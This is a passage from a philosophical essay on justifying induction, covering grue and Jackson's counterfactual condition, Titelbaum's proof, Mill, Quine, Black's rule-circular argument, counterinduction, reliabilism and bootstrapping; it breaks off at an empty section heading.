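Jackson therefore added a condition to the rule. We may not project a predicate if we know that the things in our sample would have lacked it without some feature that sets the sample apart. For emeralds, this feature is having been examined. An examined emerald would still have been green if we had not examined it, but it would have been bleen rather than grue, because it would have been green and unexamined. So the condition rules out projecting "grue" but not "green".

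This condition does not rule out another of Goodman's predicates, "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses not examined before *t*. All the emeroses we have examined are green, and they would still have been green if we had not examined them. Jackson's rule therefore lets us conclude that all emeroses are green, including the unexamined roses. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the requirement that the sampled things would still have belonged to the same class if they had not been examined. Emeroses fail this requirement because an unexamined emerald would not have been an emerose.

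Someone who projects "grue" can still object that the observed emeralds would have been blue if nobody had looked at them. As Warren reports, Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that Jackson can't claim to know otherwise without begging the question. Warren replies that the two positions are not symmetrical, as the definitions of "green" and "grue" are. A claim about what would have happened to an emerald is a claim about how the world works, and what we know about light and minerals leads us to reject the idea that emeralds owe their colour to being looked at. Scientists gained that knowledge through observation, induction and inference to the best explanation, and we may rely on it when someone invents a new predicate.

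A more radical opponent agrees with us about all the actual facts. But she says that a world where the emerald is unexamined and blue is more similar to ours than one where it is unexamined and green, and she uses the most similar world to decide what would have happened. Warren answers that she no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", so her disagreement with us is only verbal. Warren may be right, but we can't infer the colour of the next emerald from facts about what a word means.

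Jackson's condition is good advice for scientists, who do worry about whether their methods have affected their samples. Warren's defence of it also shows how much of our preference for "green" comes from past observation. But he relies on theories of light and minerals that have grue-like rivals, which make the same predictions about every experiment before *t*. Warren thinks that explanatory considerations count against such rivals. If so, scientists must already prefer some explanations to others that fit the data equally well, and that preference can't come from the data.

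### What evidence cannot do alone

Goodman tested only a handful of the formal theories of his time. Titelbaum proved something much more general. He considered any objective relation that might hold when evidence favours one hypothesis over another, whether people detect it with a formula, by looking for the best explanation or by trained judgement. His proof shows that no such relation can meet all of these conditions:

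1. If the evidence favours one hypothesis over a second, it does not also favour the second over the first.
2. Whether the evidence favours a hypothesis does not depend on the language in which we state them.
3. In at least one case, evidence favours one hypothesis over another although the three claims are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true or false.
4. The relation treats all predicates alike. If exchanging predicates turns each hypothesis into the other, and leaves the evidence saying the same thing, then the evidence favours neither.

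Emeralds illustrate the fourth condition. Suppose the evidence is that one emerald is both green and grue, and the two hypotheses are that a second emerald is green and that it is grue. If we exchange the words "green" and "grue", the evidence stays the same and the hypotheses trade places. So the evidence can't favour "green" unless we treat the two words differently. This is still true if we add that nobody has examined the second emerald before *t* and that it is either green or blue, because in this vocabulary that means it is green or grue but not both, which also stays the same when we exchange the words.

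The proof also covers ordinary hypotheses. In one of Titelbaum's examples, someone draws a ball from a well-shaken urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, and we learn that its number is between 1 and 5. Compare two hypotheses about the number, "odd" and "between 4 and 7". What we have learned seems to favour "odd", because two of the remaining possibilities (1 and 3) fit only that hypothesis and one (4) fits only the other. Of the other two, 5 fits both and 2 fits neither.

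Titelbaum's method removes this lead by describing the cases more finely. We can split the case of drawing a 4 in two, according to whether the ball's mass in grams has a 3 in its first decimal place. Each hypothesis then has two cases of its own, and we can pair each with one of the other hypothesis's cases. Among the numbers that the evidence rules out, 9 fits only "odd" and 6 fits only "between 4 and 7", so we pair these too. We can then invent two predicates, F and G, so that one member of each pair is F but not G and the other is G but not F. Exchanging F and G turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged, so by the fourth condition the evidence favours neither. Titelbaum shows how to construct such predicates for any three logically independent claims, provided there is always some further independent property, like the decimal place, to divide the cases by.

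The natural response is to count the two ways of drawing a 4 as one case, but this gives the numbers on the balls a special status that F and G don't get. Anyone who thinks the evidence favours "odd" needs some preference of this kind before the evidence comes in.

Titelbaum proved his result for simple languages, which have names, one-place predicates and words like "and" and "not", but no way of saying "all" or "some". He thinks the best objection to the result is that evidence may favour hypotheses only when it has a more complicated structure than these languages can express. He replies that creatures who could gather only simple evidence would then have no reason to predict anything, which is hard to believe. This reply makes the objection unattractive but doesn't refute it.

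Goodman's account of justification suggests that we might work out which predicates are good and what the evidence supports at the same time, adjusting each to fit the other. Titelbaum answers that if the result depends on where we start, people who start with "grue" may properly reach different conclusions from ours. If instead everyone ends up favouring "green", even those who started with "grue" in its place, then the process of adjustment must itself treat the two words differently.

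Titelbaum sees three possible responses. A rationalist can say that we know a priori which properties are special. Titelbaum admits that he can't show that this is impossible, but it requires much more than a priori knowledge that nature is regular, since we would have to know which regularities to expect. Analysing the meaning of "evidence" or "similarity" won't produce a list of those regularities, and what seems obvious to reason has changed since Aristotle.

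One could also say that natural properties determine which hypotheses the evidence favours, even though nobody can tell when it favours one. Titelbaum finds this hard to reconcile with the history of astronomy. The followers of Copernicus could tell that their evidence favoured a sun-centred system, although they were badly wrong about the basic properties of the heavens.

Titelbaum holds that, except where logic settles the matter, evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to something the person brings to it, such as a language, an upbringing or a set of priors. Suppose someone has seen a thousand green emeralds and expects the next one after *t* to be green and not blue. The thousand emeralds fit "green before *t* and green afterwards" and "green before *t* and blue afterwards" equally well, so she must have given the first a higher prior before seeing any emeralds. This view fits the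 proof well, but it implies that someone whose priors favour "grue" can look at the same thousand emeralds, make no mistake in her reasoning, and expect the next one after *t* to be blue.

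## Can past success show that induction works?

If Titelbaum is right, scientists need some preference among hypotheses before their evidence can favour any of them. An empiricist may reply that earlier experience supplied this preference, so scientists need no a priori principle. On this view, the chemist expects the thirteenth sample of bismuth to behave like the first twelve because people learned long ago that substances behave regularly and which of their properties vary.

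### Mill's law of causation

John Stuart Mill developed a version of this reply in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the Method of Difference, one of his methods for finding causes, an experimenter compares two situations that are alike except that one contains an extra factor. Suppose a chemist prepares two identical flasks of a solution, drops a grain of dust into one, and sees crystals form only in that flask. Nothing the flasks had in common can explain the difference, so she concludes that the dust made the crystals form. But this follows only if something made them form, because if crystals sometimes form without a cause, they may have done so here.

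The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science* calls this eliminative induction, because the scientist starts with a list of possible causes and crosses them off. Mill saw that all his methods relied on the principle that every event has a cause that it invariably follows. He called this the law of causation and asked what evidence we have for it.

Many philosophers of Mill's time answered that we believe it by instinct and cannot help doing so. Mill objected that a belief is not evidence for itself, however strongly people hold it. He also denied that this belief is unavoidable. Aristotle had accepted that some things happen by chance, and Mill thought anyone used to abstract thinking could imagine a distant region of the stars where events follow one another at random.

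Mill concluded that people had learned the law from experience. They began with narrow regularities, such as food nourishing and fire burning, and generalized from these to all events. They did this by simple enumeration, which means concluding that something always happens because one has often seen it happen and never seen it fail.

Mill admitted that simple enumeration often misleads, as it did when Europeans believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia. But he thought the method became safer as the generalization became wider. A claim about swans may hold in Europe only because of some local circumstance. Any event, at any time or place, could be an exception to a claim about all events, so Mill reasoned that if there were exceptions, somebody would have come across one. He therefore thought that the law of causation, the widest generalization about how events follow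 one another, was the best supported.

The law could then strengthen the narrower laws that had led people to it. Mill wrote that it "adds to them as much proof as it receives from them". Nearly every causal law has apparent exceptions, as when a medicine that usually works fails to cure a patient. Someone who knew only about the medicine might lose confidence in it. But if she also believes that everything has a cause, she will look for whatever interfered, and if she finds it, the failure no longer counts against the medicine.

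Experience can also show which inductions to trust. Mill asked why Europeans should have been readier to believe in black swans than in men with heads beneath their shoulders, when they had never seen either. He answered that animals vary more in colour than in anatomy, and that people had learned this from observation.

Mill himself raised the obvious criticism that he used narrow inductions to support the law of causation and then used the law to support narrow inductions. He replied that a general truth does not prove the particular cases under it. The deaths of many other people are our evidence both that Lord Palmerston, a politician of the day, will die and that everyone will. In the same way, past experience supports both the law of causation and the chemist's conclusion about the dust. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he assumed the law in proving it. People made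 rough inductions, used them to reach the law, and then used the law to correct the rough inductions.

But this whole account depends on simple enumeration, and Mill said little to defend it. He thought it absurd to call "food nourishes" unreliable, although Hume had asked about this very inference. Max Black's encyclopedia article *Induction* (1967) argues that Mill rested his whole programme on the method he considered weakest and then begged the question in defending it.

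Mill's point about width doesn't help, because people have observed only past events, and local circumstances might be missing in the future just as they might be in distant places. Mill said it would be folly to assume that the law holds in distant parts of the stellar regions. He claimed it only for the part of the universe we can observe, with "a reasonable degree of extension to adjacent cases". He did not explain why next year counts as an adjacent case when a remote star does not.

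Quantum physics has since cast doubt on Mill's law too. On the usual understanding, nothing determines exactly when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If that is correct, exceptions to the law were happening all around Mill, unnoticed. An empiricist can at least point out that experiments led physicists to doubt the law, as one would expect if it had always rested on experience.

### Methods as things we have learned

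Quine extended this approach to all our beliefs. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he compared them to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When a prediction fails, we have to change some of our beliefs, but we can choose which. We could even give up a law of logic, as some people had proposed to simplify quantum mechanics. On this view, no belief is justified apart from experience, because experience supports or undermines our beliefs as a whole.

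The Australian philosopher Michael Devitt defends the same view. He holds that the empirical way scientists use is the only way of knowing anything, including how to do science. Medical researchers, for example, learned from experience, rather than from first principles, to compare a new drug with a dummy pill. They adopted the practice after finding that patients who took dummy pills often got better.

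Quine often compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, an image he took from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, researchers can test one method while relying on the rest.

BonJour objects that we need some standard for deciding whether a change to our beliefs is an improvement. If the standard is simplicity, we can ask why a simpler set of beliefs is more likely to be true. We can't answer that our simplest set of beliefs includes the belief that simplicity is a sign of truth, because someone who preferred complicated theories could defend that preference in the same way. Devitt admits that nobody has a detailed theory of how experience supports beliefs, but he points out that rationalists lack one too, and that they also have to explain how reason alone could tell us about the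 world.

Devitt's point is fair against rationalists, but it does not show that experience alone can justify our methods. When researchers tested dummy pills, they assumed that later patients would resemble the ones they had studied. They would assume something similar in testing any other method, so they always rely on some assumption of this kind. Quine recognized this when he wrote that "the Humean predicament is the human predicament". He thought that worries about circularity lose their point once philosophers stop hoping to deduce science from observations. His view therefore requires that we be allowed to use induction to support induction.

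### Black's self-supporting argument

Black argued in the 1950s that we may. He considered a rule, which he called R, for making inferences of this form:

- Most As that people have examined, under widely varying conditions, were B.
- So the next A will probably be B.

An A can be anything, including a use of R itself. Call a use of R successful if it leads to a true conclusion. If we put "uses of R with true premises" for "As" and "successful" for "B", we get Black's self-supporting argument:

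- Most uses of R with true premises that people have examined, under widely varying conditions, were successful.
- So the next use of R with a true premise will probably be successful.

Black's premise is only about past uses of R, so his argument is rule-circular, not premise-circular. The Internet Encyclopedia credits the distinction to the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who drew it in 1953 and also defended arguments like Black's. A premise-circular argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion, because anyone who doubts the conclusion already doubts one of the premises. But someone who doubts that R will work next time can still accept Black's premise.

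She may refuse to take the next step, though. Peter Achinstein, an American philosopher of science, objected in 1962 that the argument is circular after all. Anyone who offers it as a reason must assume that R is a good rule, meaning one that usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. The arguer therefore assumes the conclusion, though not as a stated premise. Huber agrees in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, reasoning that an inductive argument for a principle of induction is presumably strong only by the standard of that principle, and so presupposes that the principle usually leads to truths.

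Black replied that people can use a rule properly without first knowing that it is reliable. This seems right. Hume's child, who keeps her hand away from candles after a burn, has no opinion about rules of inference. If she needed to show that her rule was reliable before using it, she would need another rule to show it with, and could never begin. (James Van Cleve and David Papineau go further and claim that rule-circularity is harmless as long as the rule is in fact reliable.)

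But Black's readers, unlike the child, have asked whether they should trust R, and the argument gives them an answer only if they already do. In his article, Black accepts something close to this, conceding that inductive support for induction "does not go to the roots of the philosophical perplexity".

### Expecting the opposite

Salmon asked why we should not expect the remaining black balls to taste of quinine when every one so far has tasted of licorice. Counterinductivists would not expect licorice, because they think that whatever has usually happened will usually not happen from now on. If *m* out of *n* observed As have been B, an inductivist expects about *m*/*n* of the others to be B, while a counterinductivist expects about 1 − *m*/*n*.

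Suppose a counterinductivist has made 100 predictions and 90 of them have failed. We tell him that his method is hopeless. He answers that only 10 of his 100 predictions have succeeded, so by his rule he should expect 1 − 10/100, or 90 per cent, of the rest to succeed. Meanwhile an inductivist has made 100 predictions and 90 have come true. Each of them can use their own rule to forecast how well both rules will do:

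| | Future success of induction (90 out of 100 so far) | Future success of counterinduction (10 out of 100 so far) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by the inductivist | 90% | 10% |
| Forecast by the counterinductivist | 10% | 90% |

The inductivist and the counterinductivist agree about which past predictions came true. The counterinductivist's argument for his rule is rule-circular, like Black's, and its premise is just as true. If Black's argument gives us a reason to trust induction simply because its conclusion follows by induction, the counterinductivist has the same kind of reason to trust his own rule.

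The counterinductivist's confidence depends on his continuing to fail. Suppose only 10 of his first 100 predictions came true, but 90 of his next 100 do. He now has 100 successes in 200 attempts, so he expects to be right only half the time. If he goes on succeeding, he will have to expect more failures than successes. An inductivist would have the opposite difficulty. If 90 of her 100 predictions had failed, she would have to expect most of her later ones to fail too. But that expectation is itself an induction, so she would have reason to distrust it as well. Whether either rule supports itself therefore depends on its track record. If we think it much worse for a rule to support itself only when it has been failing, that is because we take past failure to be a sign of future failure, which the counterinductivist denies.

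The Internet Encyclopedia answers that we should trust a way of reasoning until we have a reason to doubt it. We have no particular reason to doubt induction, whereas counterinduction has usually led to false conclusions. We also have to trust our other faculties in this way. As the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey noted, we can check memory only by using memory, since we have to remember how the tests came out. This is sensible advice for people who already reason inductively, as almost everyone does. But the case against counterinduction rests on its past failures, and only someone who already accepts induction would count those as evidence against it.

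Counterinduction is also easy to argue against, because its record is so bad. People who project "grue", by contrast, have the same record as we do, so if we have been right 90 times in 100, so have they. They can take this to show that predictions like theirs will keep succeeding, just as we do with ours. A principle of "innocent until proven guilty" would therefore permit their method as well.

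We might try to avoid the circle by using different rules at different levels. In the textbook *Choice and Chance*, the American philosopher Brian Skyrms describes a system whose lowest level has rules for arguing about ordinary things. The next level has rules for arguing about the success of those arguments, and so on without end. Nobody uses a rule to support itself. But a counterinductivist can build the same system. When his predictions about balls fail, he uses his second-level rule to predict that they will soon succeed. When that prediction fails too, he uses his third-level rule to predict that his second-level rule will forecast better.

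Huber considers several principles of induction that support one another and points out that if there are only finitely many, we are still in a circle, though a larger one. He allows that an infinite series of principles would escape this, but he thinks the inductivist has to show that such a series can justify anything. (Norton also appeals to mutual support, but among particular facts and inferences in the sciences, without any general rule of induction.)

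### Achilles and the Tortoise

Defenders of self-support have another reply, which is that critics are asking for something that nobody can supply even for deduction. They usually cite a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), in which the two discuss a piece of geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
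- (Z) So those two sides are equal.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise grants this too, and they can go on like this for ever.

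The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles adds but refuses to infer the conclusion. The rule he refuses to use is modus ponens, by which we conclude *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Henderson draws the lesson that accepting a statement of a rule is different from being prepared to use the rule. This supports Braithwaite's distinction between premises and rules. It also suggests that no argument could persuade someone who refused to use any rule, so it may be unreasonable to demand an argument for induction. Henderson quotes the philosopher Marc Lange, who makes this point by saying that for a fundamental form of reasoning "there is nowhere more basic to turn".

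The comparison extends to bad rules, because a bad deductive rule can also support itself, as the British philosopher Susan Haack showed in 1976. Her example was a rule she called "modus morons", which lets us conclude *p* from *q* and "if *p* then *q*". By this rule, we could conclude that it is raining because the street is wet and rain makes the street wet, although someone may have washed the street. We usually defend modus ponens by reasoning from the meaning of "if", and that reasoning itself uses modus ponens. Haack constructed a similar defence of modus morons, which starts from the same meaning of "if" and uses modus morons. So if we cannot use rule-circular arguments to tell good inductive rules from bad ones, we cannot use them to tell good deductive rules from bad ones either.

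Nobody concludes from this that modus morons is as good as modus ponens. We can describe a case in which modus morons leads from truths to a falsehood, as with the washed street, but it is very hard to see how anyone could do so for modus ponens. Induction is like modus morons here, because we can easily imagine a loaf that looks like all the others and poisons us. This is no criticism of induction, since its conclusions are only meant to be probable. But it means that we cannot defend induction as most people would defend modus ponens, by saying that we cannot conceive of a counterexample.

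Most empiricists would add that modus ponens is valid because of what "if" means, so we can know a priori that it is valid. They cannot say the same about the claim that induction usually leads to truths, because that claim is synthetic. Devitt and Quine cannot separate the two cases this way, since they think our logic rests on experience too. They can use Carroll's dialogue to argue that lacking a non-circular defence is not a special fault of induction. But a sceptic could take the same dialogue as a reason to doubt deduction as well, and Haack thought that deduction was no easier to justify than induction.

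### Judging one's reasoning with the same reasoning

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a form of self-support in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He imagines creatures who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep reasoning in a way that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own rule makes another failure less likely.

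Yudkowsky accepts that such creatures are possible, and that the rules of probability alone would not correct them. In his example, someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If we assume that each ball had the same fixed chance of being red, and that this chance was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. But if we assume that the urn began with ten balls of each colour, and that nobody has put any back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. Both assumptions gave a probability of 1/2 before the draws, so the same evidence lowered it under the first and raised it under the second. It is therefore sometimes correct to expect the opposite of what has usually happened, but the creatures are mistaken to reason this way about the whole world.

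Yudkowsky's answer is to keep questioning his own reasoning while using it, because he has nothing else to reason with. He predicts that the future will resemble the past at the simplest and most stable level he can find, because this has usually worked. If the universe is simple, that would explain why it has worked, and natural selection explains how his brain came to be suited to such a universe. When asked to justify any of this, he repeats the same circular reasoning.

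Yudkowsky denies that this licenses every kind of circular reasoning. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Writing the sentences involved no contact with helium, so the figure could be right only by coincidence. Natural selection does connect brains with their surroundings, since animals whose expectations were badly wrong tended to die. In effect, he allows rule-circular arguments and rejects premise-circular ones. His reason for treating them differently is that we can explain how our reasoning might have come to match the world.

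The explanation is a good one for anyone who already believes in biology, but biologists reached it by induction, and it covers only expectations that worked in the past. Yudkowsky does not claim to have an argument that would persuade someone who started with nothing, and he says that no argument could be explained to a rock. He also admits that a person with a slip of paper reading "Trust me" may insist that the slip is a reflective loop like his own, and he relies on common sense to tell the two apart.

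Even so, using induction to test induction can teach us something, because the test could have gone badly. Henderson reports that defenders of self-support now value it mainly as a check on whether our beliefs are consistent. Papineau says that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". Scientists could have found that their inductions mostly failed, or that human memory was too poor for anyone to have kept a true record of them, and then they would have had to give something up. They do sometimes find that particular rules fail. A naturalist who generalizes about the colour of a species from one valley may discover that most such generalizations are wrong, which gives her a reason, by her own standards, to look at more valleys first. Black thought that inductive rules could correct themselves in this way.

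Passing the check does not show that a rule is good, because conflicting rules can pass it. Our rule passes, and so does the rule of someone who projects "grue", which has the same record of success. Yudkowsky's creatures pass because their rule has always failed, which they take as a sign that it will succeed next time. Most of us never seriously consider reasoning as they do, but we did not come to prefer our own rule by comparing the records, since we would first have to decide whether past success is a sign of future success or of future failure.

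## Is it enough that induction is in fact reliable?

Hume's child, who keeps her hand away from candles after a burn, has no argument for expecting the next flame to hurt her. Most of us would still call her expectation justified. If it is, premise 12 of Hume's argument is false, because an inference can be justified even when no chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Many philosophers think her inference is justified as long as inferences like it usually turn out right.

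### Justification without an argument

A thermometer indicates the temperature because of how the air affects it, whether or not anyone has checked it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, David Armstrong used this comparison in 1973 to explain how a belief can count as knowledge. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave a similar account of justification. Goldman wanted to explain our ordinary standards, not to propose stricter ones. We think poorly of beliefs that come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, and Goldman explained this by the fact that these processes often lead to false beliefs. Seeing, remembering and careful reasoning mostly lead to true ones. On his view, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield truths, and the believer need not know that it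 does.

Inference needs a further condition, since even good reasoning can lead to falsehoods if it starts from them. Goldman called a process conditionally reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs when it starts from true ones. An inferred belief is justified if a conditionally reliable process produced it from justified beliefs. So the chemist is justified in believing that all bismuth melts at 271 °C if she was justified in believing her twelve readings and generalizing as she did tends to produce true beliefs from true ones.

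Her justification then depends partly on facts outside her mind. A second chemist might have the same readings and thoughts but live in a world where melting points vary from lump to lump, and just happen to have picked twelve similar lumps. A reliabilist can say that the first chemist is justified and the second is not. Philosophers who accept such differences are externalists. Internalists think that whatever justifies a belief must lie within the believer's mental life, so they have to treat the two chemists alike.

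Job de Grefte (2020), in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, argues that only internalists face a problem of induction. For an internalist, whatever justifies the chemist's belief is in her mind, so she should be able to find it by reflection and turn it into an argument, but Hume showed that there is no such argument. An externalist can hold that the uniformity of nature justifies her belief even though nobody can show that nature is uniform. Without claiming that induction is reliable, de Grefte argues that the lack of an argument for it should not trouble a reliabilist, because for all Hume showed, nature may well be uniform.

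Norton agrees that Hume's problem does not arise for de Grefte's reliabilist, but he denies that this solves it. He takes the problem to be whether one claim supports another, so he thinks it remains unanswered even if the difficulty disappears when we ask about people's beliefs instead. A reliabilist could reply that evidence supports a conclusion just when conclusions drawn in that way tend to be true. That would link the question about support to the question about beliefs, but we would still not know whether the conclusions we draw by induction tend to be true.

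### Van Cleve's argument

Van Cleve tried to show in 1984 that they do. He combined reliabilism with an argument from induction's past record, roughly as follows:

1. Most of the inductive inferences I have drawn from true premises have had true conclusions.
2. So most inductive inferences from true premises have true conclusions.
3. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it from justified beliefs.
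4. So the beliefs I reach by induction from justified beliefs are themselves justified.

The step from 1 to 2 is an induction, so the argument is rule-circular. Van Cleve thought this was harmless given reliabilism. According to reliabilism, if induction is in fact reliable and I am justified in believing 1, then I am justified in inferring 2, even if I have never wondered whether induction is reliable. So I do not need to establish 2 before I can properly infer it.

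The child's belief about candles does not depend on this argument, since on a reliabilist account it was already justified. A philosopher who follows the argument gains a justified belief that beliefs like the child's are justified. Papineau explains why this second belief is worth having in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, the title of both his 1992 article and a later book chapter. Some reliabilists tell the sceptic that people can know things without knowing that they know them. Papineau accepts this about ordinary people, but he points out that reliabilist philosophers assert that induction yields knowledge, so it is fair to ask for their grounds. He answers that they can look at how past inductions turned out and generalize, as they would to settle any other question of fact.

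Papineau addresses his argument to people who already reason inductively and have found no reason to stop. He does not expect it to persuade a counterinductivist. He suggests that the demand for an argument that would persuade any thinker is left over from the idea that knowledge requires certainty. This seems a fair response to imaginary creatures with strange habits, but a sceptic can also be an ordinary person who reasons inductively and wonders whether she should. Papineau can tell her only that her ordinary methods give her no cause for concern when she applies them to themselves.

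### "A stone instead of bread"

The American philosopher William Alston accepted that a reliable source of belief can justify the belief that it is reliable, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his complaint that this is "to offer a stone instead of bread". If crystal gazing were reliable, a crystal gazer could justify his trust in it in the same way. We wanted to know which methods to trust, but we learn only that any reliable method could be used to support itself.

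The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things that "showing" induction to be reliable might mean. Someone can show it by reasoning well from justified premises, and Van Cleve has done this if induction is reliable. Or she can show it to a particular audience, who must accept her premises and her reasoning. On this account, the crystal gazer and the scientist both fail to convince a sceptic, but only the scientist has given a good argument. This position is consistent, but a reliabilist who claims to have given the good argument is assuming that induction is reliable, and the crystal gazer can assume the same of his ball.

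Norton also objects on practical grounds that people who cannot tell which of their processes are reliable cannot assess or control them, and that a process that worked in the past may stop working. Papineau replies that reliabilists can advise us to make our ways of forming beliefs more reliable by any means that work, such as practising or adjusting our instruments. But we learn what works by induction, so the advice helps only people whose inductions are already fairly good.

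### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the American philosopher Jonathan Vogel argued that reliabilism makes knowledge too easy to get. In his example, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, which is very reliable, although she has no idea whether it is. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this at many levels of fuel, she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

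Each step used a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems bound to say that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable, even though she never checked the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and took it to refute reliabilism. Richard Fumerton drew the same conclusion because reliabilists let us use induction to justify induction, a circularity he called "pathetic".

Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the trouble affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. We could avoid it by requiring that we know a source is reliable before it can give us knowledge. But to learn that one source is reliable, we would have to use another, whose reliability we would also need to know first. We don't have infinitely many sources, so we would eventually go in a circle or know nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that most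 philosophers would rather accept that some knowledge comes too easily than give up all knowledge, and concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory solution.

Van Cleve's argument is better than Roxanne's in one respect. She used the gauge to judge whether the gauge was right, so it could never have failed her test. When we predict that a loaf will nourish us, we find out by eating it, and the prediction can fail, so his first premise might have been false. But this defence works only for predictions about single cases. The chemist's conclusion covers all bismuth, and as Papineau acknowledges, past observation shows only that such a conclusion has held so far. If we count the chemist's law among the successes of induction, we have used induction to judge that induction was right, much as Roxanne did with her gauge.

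### Which inductions are reliable?

Norton doubts that Van Cleve's first premise is true. People see patterns in random numbers. When an illness happens to go away, they credit whatever treatment they were trying, and some take a cold day as evidence against global warming. Scientists developed statistics and controlled trials partly to correct such mistakes. Norton concludes that we need explicit methods to separate the few good patterns of inference from the many bad ones, so externalists have no real advantage.

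Nobody has counted how often inductive inferences succeed, and the result would depend on which ones we included. It would be higher if we counted the thousands of correct predictions a person makes each day by expecting the floor to hold her at every step. This is an instance of a general difficulty for reliabilists. Conee and Feldman (1998) point out that reliability is a tendency, whereas the events that cause a particular belief happen only once. We have to assign those events to a type of process before we can ask how often it succeeds. The chemist generalized from twelve cases, which often goes wrong, but she also generalized about the melting point of a pure element, which hardly ever does. Whether she is justified seems to depend on which description we choose.

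Goodman's predicates make the choice harder. Van Cleve simply assumed that we know how to keep "grue" out of our inductions, and Norton calls this "wishful thinking". A reliabilist can at least say how the predicates differ. If emeralds stay green after *t*, people who project "green" will go on being right and people who project "grue" will not. But the two habits have been equally accurate so far, so nobody can use their records to tell which is reliable.

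Papineau concedes more to these objections than Van Cleve did. He grants that generalizing from repeated instances is unreliable, and defends only the methods scientists use, which he thinks resemble Mill's eliminative induction. The researchers who traced chickenpox to a herpes virus did not need a long run of instances, because they considered only viruses and ruled out the other viruses. They did not need to know why this restriction was sound, provided that it was, but a philosopher who calls their method reliable has to explain why. Papineau's explanation is that only viruses cause infectious diseases that antibiotics fail to cure (a simplification, since some fungi do too).

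Scientists established that claim by another eliminative induction, which considered only physical agents that disrupt the body's chemistry. We can ask about that restriction too. Papineau tentatively suggests that the series ends in basic physics, where physicists consider only theories with a certain kind of simplicity. They therefore conclude that the world is simple in this way, and that simplicity explains why their method works. He denies that anyone knows a priori what this simplicity is. Untrained people find circular motion simple, for example, but physicists learned to prefer the motions that inverse-square forces produce.

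This answers Norton's complaint about untutored reasoning, because Papineau agrees that good methods had to be invented. But physicists who consider only simple theories can never conclude that the world is not simple. At worst, they will fail to find a theory that fits. Their method, like Roxanne's gauge, therefore cannot provide evidence of its own unreliability at the point where the whole series is supposed to end.

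### Innate or a priori?

Robert Nozick offered an evolutionary explanation in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) of why our expectations do so well, even if experience alone cannot tell us which regularities to expect. As Huemer summarises it, some of our ancestors found inductive reasoning convincing, and they left more descendants than others because it usually led them to true beliefs. Nozick was an externalist about reasons, so he could hold that this explains both why we reason inductively and why we are right to.

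Norton thinks our natural inclinations favour safety over accuracy. Someone who gives up all red berries after eating one bad one has probably drawn a false conclusion, but she misses only a few meals, so natural selection will not eliminate the habit. Selection has also shaped our habits, including the inborn sense of similarity Quine describes, only through past cases, so we need induction to conclude that they will keep serving us well.

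Huemer argues that even if Nozick is right and reliabilism is true, this does not save empiricism, because every induction depends on credences that observation cannot supply. An externalist can say that these starting credences are justified because they are well calibrated, which means, for instance, that about nine in ten of the claims to which people give a credence of 0.9 are true. But observation then plays no part in justifying them, and Huemer calls the result "a theory of innate justified beliefs". A reliabilist could still be an empiricist by holding that only observation, and inference from it, can justify anything, but she would then have to say that the starting credences are unjustified.

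An empiricist may object that "innate" does not mean "a priori", since an inborn expectation that thunder brings bad luck has no justification. But for a reliabilist, an inborn credence that is also well calibrated is justified, and it doesn't depend on observation, so it is a priori in the usual sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Goldman first set out a theory of knowledge based on reliable processes in a 1975 paper on innate knowledge.

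Our starting credences may well come from evolution. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1941 that we each inherit the forms of thought Kant considered a priori, and that the world shaped them through natural selection over many generations. But this origin would not make our starting credences conclusions from our ancestors' experience, because selection depends on who leaves children, and it would have had the same effect if none of our ancestors had remembered anything they saw.

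Huemer's point can also apply to credences that are not innate. A physics student may pick up a preference for simple theories from her teachers, without any evidence for it or inborn tendency towards it. If the preference is reliable, a reliabilist can count it as justified, and this justification does not come from observation either.

Huemer therefore seems to be right, given his definition of empiricism. But this is a limited result, because empiricists have mostly objected to the idea that people can discover what the world is like by thinking about it, and a reliabilist need not suppose that anyone can. For the reliabilist, nobody has to see why their starting credences are correct, or even know that they have them. BonJour and other internalist rationalists would not accept this as the kind of a priori justification they defend.

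### Trust without evidence

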